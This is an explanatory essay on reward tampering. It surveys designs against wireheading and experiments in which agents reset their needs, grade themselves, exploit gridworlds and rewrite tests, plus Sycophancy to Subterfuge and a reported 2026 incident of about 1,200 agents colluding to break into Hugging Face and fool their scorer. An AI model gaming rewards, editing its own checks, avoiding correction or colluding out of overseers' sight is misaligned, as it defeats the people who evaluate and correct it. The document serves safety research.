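In a causal diagram, an agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. A design that removes every such path through the reward function therefore removes the agent's instrumental motive to alter that function. An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, so the presence of a path doesn't prove that the agent has such a motive.

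In the care home, the residents' condition should determine the monitors' readings, and the readings should determine the reward. The designers' purpose should determine the rule that connects readings to reward. Each kind of tampering breaks one of these links:

| What the robot alters | Link that breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The implemented reward function | From readings to reward | It rewrites the program to pay 10 whatever the monitors report |
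| The feedback | From the designers' purpose to the rule | It hides complaints that would lead the designers to correct the rule |
| The inputs | From the residents' condition to the readings | It sets both dials to 10 |

The rocks-and-diamonds grid shows how tampering with the function or its feedback can pay. In this version, the reward at each step is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

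The designer intends a to be 1 and b to be −1, but the program starts with the signs reversed, so it rewards rocks. Two squares on the grid hold these numbers, and each number changes sign when the agent steps on its square. A user stands on another square and sets both numbers to their intended values when the agent visits.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both numbers to 1, stays away from the user and pushes everything into the goal area. It then earns 3 a step, although the result is worth −1 under the intended rule. If it had visited the user and collected only the diamond, it would have earned 1.

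### Judging the future by the present rule

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. According to Everitt and colleagues, his solution was to have the agent score its plans with the reward function it has now. Let R₁ be the rule at the first step, R₂ the rule at the second, and so on, and let s₂, s₃ and so on be the states that follow. An ordinary agent chooses its first action to maximise the expected value of

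R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

while Schmidhuber's agent maximises

R₁(s₂) + R₁(s₃) + …

The ordinary agent gains by turning R₂ into a rule that always returns the maximum, but Schmidhuber's agent does not, because R₂ doesn't appear in its sum.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, explains the same change with a box that issues rewards. An agent that wants high output from the box has a reason to hack it, even if the box issues punishments for trying. But suppose the agent runs the expected outcomes of its plans through the box and picks the plan with the best score. The box then also scores the plan to hack it, and gives that plan a low score.

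A difficulty remains, because the user may change the rule later. An agent could spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. If the agent takes such changes into account when it plans, it has a reason to prevent the correction, since its later self would undo its work. If it plans as though it will always follow its present rule, it has no reason either to prevent a correction or to seek one. With two rocks and one diamond, the results are:

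| Agent | What it does | Reward it observes per step | Reward by the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Makes both numbers 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its present rule and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its present rule and ignores future changes | Meets the user on its way, then collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

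The agent that protects its reward function does even worse by the intended rule than the agent that tampers, because the function it protects is mistaken. The agent that ignores future changes does well only because the user stands on its route. It would not have gone looking for someone to correct it. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the rule from accidents or to let the user change it.

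Their argument also assumes that the rule scores states of the world, not later versions of the rule, and that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could see the rule, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. For the agent that plans for changes, the rule must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter its rule just to learn from the user's reaction.

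When these assumptions hold, the agent chooses plans by the rule its designers gave it and gains nothing by rewriting its program. But a robot that scores its plans by 2h + c will still leave the residents alone all day. It can also still tamper with its inputs. If the present rule adds the square roots of the two readings, a plan to set both dials to 10 scores 6.32, and the robot sets the dials.

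### Utility over histories

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should assign utility to its whole history of actions and observations. In the care home, a utility function can then score a history in which the agent spent an hour setting the dials lower than one without tampering, even if both end with the same readings.

Everitt and colleagues argue that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed, non-random policy reliably does the task. The function can reward the agent for as long as it has followed that policy. In one version of the grid, it would give reward only if the agent took one step up, then moved right and then stopped. As they point out, a designer who could write such a function could usually program the behaviour directly. A useful function has to detect both success and tampering, however the agent brings them about. Even then it can't punish an agent that has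 already replaced it, so designers would have to combine it with a defence such as Schmidhuber's.

Dewey also described an agent that learns its utility function. It starts with several candidates, and its history determines how probable each is. The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich to someone's home or workplace. If each destination is equally likely to be the right one and a correct delivery is worth 1, the drone's present utility function values each destination at 0.5, so finding out which is right seems to add nothing. The drone sees the benefit only if it judges the plan by the utility function it will have after finding out, which values the plan at 1.

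This is the opposite of Schmidhuber's solution, and it looks risky because the agent now judges its plans by a function that its actions can affect. According to the post, traditional wireheading is still impossible, because the agent updates its utility function by an abstract rule rather than by a physical change to a stored number. This addresses the risk that a drone edits its own memory, but not the risk that it persuades the customer to say "home" because home is nearer.

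### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard's agent, from *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), uses its actions and observations to build a model of its environment, then applies its utility function to that model. If such a robot sets the company dial to 10, its model should contain a stuck dial and residents who are as lonely as before. Its utility doesn't rise, because it depends on the residents in the model. The design aims to make reward depend on the goods themselves again, using observations only as evidence about them.

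Everitt and colleagues test the idea on a grid where the agent can see only four squares at a time. By visiting a certain square, the agent can add a fake diamond that moves with its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. An ordinary reward maximiser fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal. An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs has no reason to do this if those beliefs represent where the real diamonds are.

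Whether they do depends on what the agent can observe. In the grid, trying to add a fifth picture clears the view, so a model trained to predict what the agent will see later can do better by representing the positions of the real diamonds. But if the care home's company monitor has always counted the television as conversation, and nothing else the robot observes depends on company, a model trained to predict the readings needs to represent only the sound of voices. The robot's beliefs could then predict its observations very well and still contain nothing about company for the utility function to use.

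The utility function also has to interpret the beliefs correctly. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour under the second, even though the world had not changed. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its model from changing, whereas one that ignores future changes to its model has no such motive.

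Finally, the utility function must not reward the condition of the sensors, which are also part of the modelled world. Everitt and Hutter show that this requirement only needs to hold approximately. If changing only the sensors never moves utility by more than ε from its value with working sensors, the agent can gain at most ε by breaking them. A small ε therefore gives the agent little incentive to break them, but the designer must know enough about how the agent represents the world to keep ε small.

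### Restricting what the agent may do to its evidence

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of reward without writing a utility function over the agent's model. In their value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. Without restrictions, the agent wireheads just as an ordinary reward maximiser does, so they limit the actions it can choose.

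The agent makes two predictions about each state s. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r there, taking the condition of its sensors into account. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true utility of the state, given what the agent now believes about the candidate utility functions. The agent may take an action only if, for every state the action might lead to and every possible reward,

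B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The chess agent gives a 2/3 probability to its judge wanting a win and 1/3 to its judge wanting a loss. If it loses with a working sensor, it expects to observe a reward of 1 with probability 1/3, which is also the probability that a loss is truly worth 1, so the rule allows this plan. If it loses with the sensor stuck at 1, it expects to observe 1 with certainty, but the probability that a loss is worth 1 is still 1/3. The rule forbids this second plan, so the agent chooses the neutral position over losing with a working sensor.

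Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction, the value of an action is the true utility the agent currently expects it to produce. The observed reward doesn't affect this value, so the agent can't gain by forging it, but it can still learn. They compare this to looking in a fridge, where deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. They base this on a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which they call the conservation of expected ethics.

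One advantage of this design is that nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering. In Everitt and Hutter's toy world, the ordinary reward maximiser always chose the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent first worked out how probable each of ten utility functions was, using two states in which the designers knew that the sensor worked. Under most settings, the restriction then allowed it to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

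The restriction doesn't prevent all tampering. In the neutral position, both candidate utility functions predict a reward of 0, so jamming the sensor at 0 passes the test. The agent has no motive to do this, but nothing stops it. More seriously, the candidates might include a function under which the judge wants high readings for their own sake. That function is consistent with any reward the agent observes, whether or not the sensor works. If the agent gives it enough weight, it can wirehead while believing that this is what the judge wants. The designers must also be right about which states have working sensors, because a faulty monitor in those states would give the agent false beliefs. Everitt and Hutter also leave tasks with more than one step as an open question.

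### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Agents that learn their goals while they work have many chances to influence what they learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, distinguish two ways a learning process can resist this influence. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever career the parent names. Being a banker is easier, so its reward is 10, while the reward for being a doctor is 1.

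| What the child believes about the parents | What the choice of parent does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing, because both answers reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | It can change the answer, but not the chance of each answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides the answer | Riggable |

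A reward-learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is, so that the agent's observations are only evidence about which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process, if the set of possible environments is large enough, there is an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history.

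An unriggable reward process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward and deliberately loses.

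A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both careers, so that asking the father is better by either career's standard. A child who knows what each parent will say still asks the mother, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions produces this behaviour.

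Their remedy is to make the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned under some fixed default policy. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now can write its own goal, but it can't influence a goal that was written there an hour ago. If its goal is instead what would have been written there had nobody turned it on, the agent can still write a message, but the message reveals nothing about what it is supposed to maximise.

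They tested this on a small grid. Money to the north was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope to the south was worth 1 to a doctor, and every move cost 0.1. The father was closer than the mother. An agent that asked neither parent gave each career a probability of one half. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct:

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
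|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, although it knows what she will say | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying. The ordinary learner can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but its reward function changes only if it asks, so it avoids asking. The equivalent in the care home would be a robot that avoided the staff because it predicted they would correct it.

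Everitt and colleagues describe another uninfluenceable design, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. On the grid of rocks and diamonds, this agent goes straight to the user to learn which to collect, if it knows the user is trustworthy. The counterfactual agent does not need to go to the user if it can predict what the user would have told it.

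Both designs aim to make the reward function depend on what people want again, but they can still fail in other ways. They give the agent a reason to seek information, which it might do by interrogating the user forcefully. The agent that treats corrections as evidence needs a model of how people's corrections relate to what they want, and it can't learn this model from experience because it never observes the intended reward. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should have accepted. The counterfactual agent may also ignore a correction the user would not have made under the default policy.

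The designers also have to get the learning process right before the agent starts running. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. They add that even "asking a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent ignores possible future changes to its learning process, so it has no reason to resist them. The users could then replace the process if it caused problems.

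### When the agent changes the judge

Suppose the designers define everything correctly, and the robot's reward is the residents' sincere verdict on their day. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the agent might then be motivated to change what people value. Their example is a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. Such an agent would identify human judgement correctly, then change it to make it easier to satisfy.

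Suppose the residents of the care home normally rate a day at V, and the robot can spend an hour giving them a pill that makes them rate every day at 10. If the reward is their evening rating, the robot hands out the pill. If the reward is how they would have rated the day by the values they held that morning, the robot doesn't, because it could score at most 4.24 in the remaining nine hours, compared with 4.47 for an ordinary day.

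*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes a design that allows this separation. The agent asks each person in its model to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1, then averages the answers. A version of the utility function with two arguments can judge an outcome by the values people hold at a different time. This removes the robot's reason to hand out the pill, but a robot that always used this morning's values would also disregard a resident who had thought carefully and changed her mind. To accept her new view and reject the pill's effects, it would need a standard for telling legitimate changes from manipulation. The robot could instead consider what the residents would have wanted if it had never arrived, but they might then have had no opinion about being looked after by a robot.

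Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem finding stable pointers to value. A pointer is an indirect reference, such as "whatever these people want", that directs the agent to values nobody has written down. It is stable if it doesn't encourage the agent to alter the thing it refers to. They observe that "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." This pattern has appeared when the repository was a button, a box or a human mind, but nobody has proved that it always holds.

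The reference to people can also fail, because the agent needs some way of recognising them. Demski and Garrabrant warn that if this recognition is only good on average, it could lead back to wireheading. For example, a robot might find things that its classifier counts as contented residents but that are not residents.

### Rewards that might be false anywhere

All these designs use some evidence that the agent or its designers can trust. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers what an agent can achieve when the reward it observes may be false. Its impossibility result applies when the agent has no other evidence.

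Suppose the care home has two lounges, and the robot observes a reward of 1 whenever it works in the east lounge and 0 whenever it works in the west. The monitors in both lounges may be accurate, or both may be wrong, so that work in the west lounge is actually worth 1 and work in the east lounge is worth 0. The robot observes the same rewards in either case, so neither more experiments nor better learning can help it tell which case it is in. If it spends a share p of its time in the east lounge, its average true reward is p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. The lower of these is at most one half, which the robot could guarantee by ignoring its reward and tossing a coin to choose a lounge.

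The robot can detect false reports about a place if it also receives information about that place from somewhere else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, feedback about a state comes from that state, so a corrupt state can produce false feedback about its own value. In the decoupled form, feedback about a state comes from other states. Suppose there are three lounges, and the staff in each report on all of them. The east lounge's staff report that work there is worth 1, but the staff in the other two report that it is worth 0. If at most one lounge sends false reports, it must be the east lounge. If two might send false reports, the robot can't tell whether the east lounge or the other two are wrong. Decoupling therefore solves the problem only if there is some limit on how widespread the corruption is, and an agent that can interfere with several lounges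 may be able to exceed that limit.

Another approach is to optimise less hard, assuming that some rewards will be wrong. A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution of actions, ranks them by reward and picks at random from the top fraction f. If the reward overestimates the true value by at most c on average over the trusted distribution, it does so by at most c/f on average over the quantiliser's choices.

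If the reference policy produces a counter day once in a thousand days, and the reward on that day is 9.5 too high, the average error is 0.0095. A robot that picks from the best 10% of days has an average error of 0.095. One that picks from the best 1% gets a counter day one time in ten, so its average error is 0.95. A robot that maximises reward chooses the counter every day, with an error of 9.5. The designer still has to find a distribution worth trusting and decide how much error to accept. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve this caution when it improves itself or builds another agent.

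### Whether any design secures tracking

Everitt and colleagues show that designers can combine several of these principles in an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, ignores future changes to that function, and applies it to its beliefs instead of its raw observations. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, such an agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward. They also say that this leaves open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

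The worthless counter shows how large that problem is. A robot with the combined design and the rule √h + √c + b will never touch its dials, rewrite its program or hide from its designers. But it will press the button for nine and a half hours a day, even though it has accurate beliefs about how lonely the residents are. With the rule √h + √c, the same design would have produced the best possible day. So the design can preserve tracking only where the rule already tracks value.

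Each of these designs secures tracking only if something else is right, such as the present rule, the agent's model of the world, the set of candidate utility functions or the choice of default policy. Moving the point of failure can still be worthwhile. A defence that merely makes tampering difficult gets weaker as agents improve, because more capable agents are better at finding ways to tamper. Designers can at least look for a mistaken rule or a badly chosen default policy before they start the agent, though any mistake they miss will do more damage if the agent optimises harder.

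Everitt and colleagues analyze the objective that designers give an agent and set aside the possibility that training produces a system with a different objective. They say the next step is to turn the principles into practical algorithms and check that they work where tampering is possible.

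## What experiments with trained agents have found

A trained agent can neglect its task even when its reward gives it no reason to. To find out why an agent failed, we have to compare how much reward it could have earned by doing the task and by cheating. If cheating earns at least as much, the fault is in the reward or in the agent's access to it. Otherwise, the agent has failed to learn which behavior earns the most reward.

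### An agent that could reset its own needs

In Metoyer's experiments, an agent fails at its task even though completing it would have earned it more reward. In the main experiment, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/640, so a quick solution is worth almost 1. To encourage useful steps towards the goal, the agent also has three artificial needs, which are to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number that starts at 0.5, rises slowly, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing.

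The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 0.75. At each step the agent earns the amount by which its drive has fallen, or loses the amount by which it has risen. Over T steps, the need-based reward adds up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

because everything in between cancels. The drive can't go below zero, so the need-based reward can never total more than 0.75, whatever the agent does. Discounting doesn't raise this limit.

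In some runs the agent had an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Using it at the start earned the full 0.75. After that, the needs had to grow before another reset earned anything, and their growth reduced the reward by as much as the reset restored. The agent's best strategy was to reset once or twice and still go to the goal. Metoyer calculated the rewards for routes like this on 200 layouts. Even on the least favourable layout, the best route earned 1.46 after discounting, about twice the most that an agent could earn without solving the task.

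The trained agents didn't learn to do this. They solved the task in 2 of 80 runs when they had the reset action and in 71 of 80 when they didn't. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it. The agents that could reset their needs usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. They chose their actions almost at random and earned about 0.7 per attempt.

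Resetting the needs is tampering, but the reward doesn't explain why the agents abandoned the task, since solving it would have doubled their total reward. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that an agent acting at random resets its needs often enough to collect nearly all the available need-based reward. The frequent small rewards for relief may then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, usually early in training, but it hardly ever learned to go back.

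Charging the agent for each reset solved the problem, if the charge was high enough:

| Cost of each reset | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 |

On a simplified grid, where Metoyer could compute the best policy exactly, a free reset added at most 0.05 to the reward. This matters for designs like Everitt and Hutter's, which limit an agent's gain from tampering to a small amount. Such a limit leaves a perfect optimiser little reason to tamper, but it may not keep an imperfect learner on its task.

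Some agents without the reset action failed in a similar way, by dropping the key and picking it up again. When needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 runs ended like this. Dropping and picking up the key relieved one need while the other two stayed high, so these agents lost reward overall. No run in the second task ended this way.

These results come from one learning algorithm, mostly with the same settings, on two small tasks. Metoyer registered 23 hypotheses in advance, and 9 failed. One of the failed hypotheses was that agents penalized 0.1 for each reset would keep resetting instead of solving the task.

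### Models that grade themselves

In Africa and Ting's experiment, by contrast, the reward gave the models no reason to do the task. They trained language models to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. The true goal was a good answer, which they measured for summaries by comparison with a reference summary. They compared three arrangements:

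| Arrangement | Does the model grade its own answer? | What is the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, accuracy was about 0.20.

The model's overconfidence accounts for part of this gap. In the honest arrangement, where grades had no effect on reward, the average grade for summaries was about 0.55 higher than the average accuracy. In the self-grade arrangement the difference was about 0.92, so control over the reward added only about 0.37 of it. On film reviews, the difference was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, and close to zero or negative when it wasn't.

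Africa and Ting call this wireheading. They prove that an optimal agent always manipulates if manipulation always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most r, where r < 1. Manipulating at a given step is better than honest work by at least 1 − r.

The experiment is stronger evidence about rewards that fail to track their goal than about agents that tamper with them, because the designers gave the model control of the grade and it didn't have to alter anything. The reward also didn't depend on the answer, so a grade of 1 earned the same for a good summary as for nonsense. Once the grades were all close to 1, the running average that the training program subtracted from them was also close to 1, which left almost nothing to reinforce.

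The other model, Mistral-7B, still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward here. The model could probably do single-digit sums already, and nothing in its training discouraged it from answering them correctly. Both models are small by current standards, and inflating a grade is about the simplest manipulation possible.

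### Gridworlds for language models

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small puzzles that Leike and colleagues published in 2017 to test learning agents. In some of them, the agent observes one reward while a hidden score records how well it did what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the puzzles into text. Three of them have different openings for abuse:

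- In Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward includes a penalty for this only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it.
- In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track. It earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also step on and off the same arrow.
- In Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomatoes. It can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered.

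Çağatan and Zhao first tested existing models without further training, then trained smaller models on the observed reward in Absent Supervisor and Boat Race. Some of the scores were:

| Puzzle | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini, no further training | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen2.5-14B, trained | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no further training | 24.1 | 48.4 |
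| Boat Race | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, trained | about 22 | about 0 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini, no further training | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, no further training | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In the Absent Supervisor environment, the reward fails to track the goal. Crossing the forbidden tile is equally bad whether or not the supervisor is present, but the observed reward penalises it only when the supervisor is there. An agent that learned to maximise this reward would take the shortcut across the tile whenever the supervisor was away.

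Çağatan and Zhao attribute the Boat Race result to a lack of exploration. The training method has the model make several attempts and reinforces those that do better than the others. The trained models found the trick with a single arrow immediately and never tried a full lap, so there was no better attempt to reinforce. The researchers also tried finer feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for varied choices, but none of these fixed the failures in the puzzles where they were tried.

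But the reward may also be partly responsible. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the highest possible observed reward is about 50, yet the model that completed laps received only 24.1, barely more than the 22 that the trained models received by going back and forth. If the two figures are comparable, a model that tried a lap would have gained little reward by switching to laps.

Tomato Watering is the only one of the three that lets the agent tamper, because the bucket changes what the agent observes without watering the tomatoes. GPT-5-mini's scores are consistent with using the bucket, but they don't show that the model meant to deceive itself. The prompt gave it only the grid, its own identity and the available actions, so it may have reached the bucket without understanding what the bucket did.

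Good behaviour can also result from a misunderstanding. In a puzzle about shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden score for not avoiding the tile that could switch it off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for something to collect.

Some of the gap between observed and hidden scores may therefore come from models not knowing the task. To test this, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. The model's hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without the instruction. They conclude that the prompt isn't the main cause. However, the instruction closed just over half of the gap between the two models, so the prompt seems to matter a good deal.

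Another puzzle, Island Navigation, shows a failure to learn from a reward that matches the intended objective exactly. The agent has to reach a goal without walking into water, and it loses 1 point for each step. The smaller models treated water as the goal, perhaps because entering either one ends the attempt. Walking into the water quickly lost fewer points than wandering until time ran out, so training reinforced it. One run of the largest model learned to reach the actual goal and scored close to the maximum, but this result wasn't consistent across runs.

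### Models that can change the test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which tampering is easy to detect. The model receives a few numbers and must combine them by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model earns reward if the test passes. It can edit both files, so it can also make the problem easier or replace the test with one that always passes. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether the answer solves the original problem.

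If the model leaves the files alone, the reward tracks correctness perfectly. If it tampers with them, the reward is 1 whatever the answer, like the care home's reward once the robot has set the dials. A correct answer also earns 1, so a model that could solve every problem would gain nothing by cheating. But Khalifa and colleagues trained models to solve the problems honestly, and the best of them got only about 78% right. Reliable cheating would have raised its average reward from about 0.78 to 1.

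When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat on their own, and the others got better at arithmetic.

The results changed when the models learned from examples before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to. After learning from this set, the models still almost never cheated, but several started within 100 training steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't learned to cheat under reinforcement learning alone, ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

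The examples seem to have produced the first few attempts at cheating, which reinforcement learning could then reward. They also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. In another experiment, with three small models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that were cheats. Models began cheating sooner when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%.

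This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that agents can learn to tamper because tampering increases their reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes changing tests as a late stage of reward hacking, which models reach as optimisation pressure grows. But in this experiment a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, learned to replace the test, so access to the test may matter as much as capability.

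Cheating also spread to other work. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and showed them a few of the tests for each. Among the solutions that passed those tests, the share that used cheats, such as copying in the expected answers, rose over training from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These figures are less certain than those for the arithmetic task because another language model decided which solutions were cheats, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

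Removing the cheats from the examples before training almost eliminated the problem and produced the 78% success rate. This requires someone to check every example against the true goal, but only once. Another remedy reduces the reward for a detected cheat from 1 to 1 − p. With p at 0.25, a cheat earns 0.75, which is less than a correct answer but more than a failure. Every penalty Khalifa and colleagues tried, from 0.25 to 0.75, brought cheating below 20%, and the models continued to improve at the task. A strict instruction not to change the tests also stopped the cheating, but the model then stopped solving the problems.

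The penalty works so well partly because any cheat in this task requires changing a file, which a simple comparison can detect. Many faults in a reward can't be detected this way. For example, a robot that collects reward by leaving the television on changes nothing that a designer would think to compare.

### Earlier evidence that models change their own reward

Denison and colleagues reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) that language models could go from simple cheating to tampering. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The models trained on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit, where the true goal was to do each task as intended. In a final environment they had not trained on, they could rewrite their own reward function, and in fewer than 1% of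 cases they did so, although nobody had trained them to. Neither further training against the simpler kinds of cheating nor training the models to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

This is tampering, but it is hard to tell how far the result applies to models in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues rated the study on whether it measures what it claims to, whether it covers the whole phenomenon, and whether its results carry over to other settings. They gave it "proceed with caution" on all three, which makes its evidence "weakly plausible" overall. This label describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely models are to tamper. The main reservation is that the series of exploitable tasks was artificial, so the study doesn't show how readily models would tamper without it.

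Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025. Countdown-Code, one of the later experiments, partly addresses their reservation, because a model produced the cheats in its examples unprompted while trying to solve the problems. But it is a small artificial task that takes a single answer, and its designers deliberately left the test open to change.

### Agents that studied their scorer

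In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The goal of the test was to solve the problems, and an automated scorer decided whether an agent had done so. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work separately, communicated on an unauthorised message board. They found a general way to cheat on the test, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheats.

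OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR concluded instead that the agents wanted to understand how the scorer worked, as summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) also describes the attack as part of the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring system.

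An agent with stolen solutions could still submit correct answers, but agents that study the scorer to get false answers accepted are trying to manipulate the measurement. Mother Jones reports that some of the problems were also impossible, so an agent could score on those only by cheating.

In the incident, agents tried to tamper with how they were scored, over several days and on a far larger scale than in any of the experiments. This doesn't settle whether they wanted reward. A test score doesn't necessarily affect training, and an agent that had learned to get its work accepted might behave the same way as one that sought reward for its own sake. There was also no comparison group, such as the same agents with a scorer they couldn't influence.

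The investigation had serious limits. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI restricted it to the week of the attack and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake.

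METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by faking results. It now wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. The Decoder reports that the researchers would examine, among other things, whether the behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning training.
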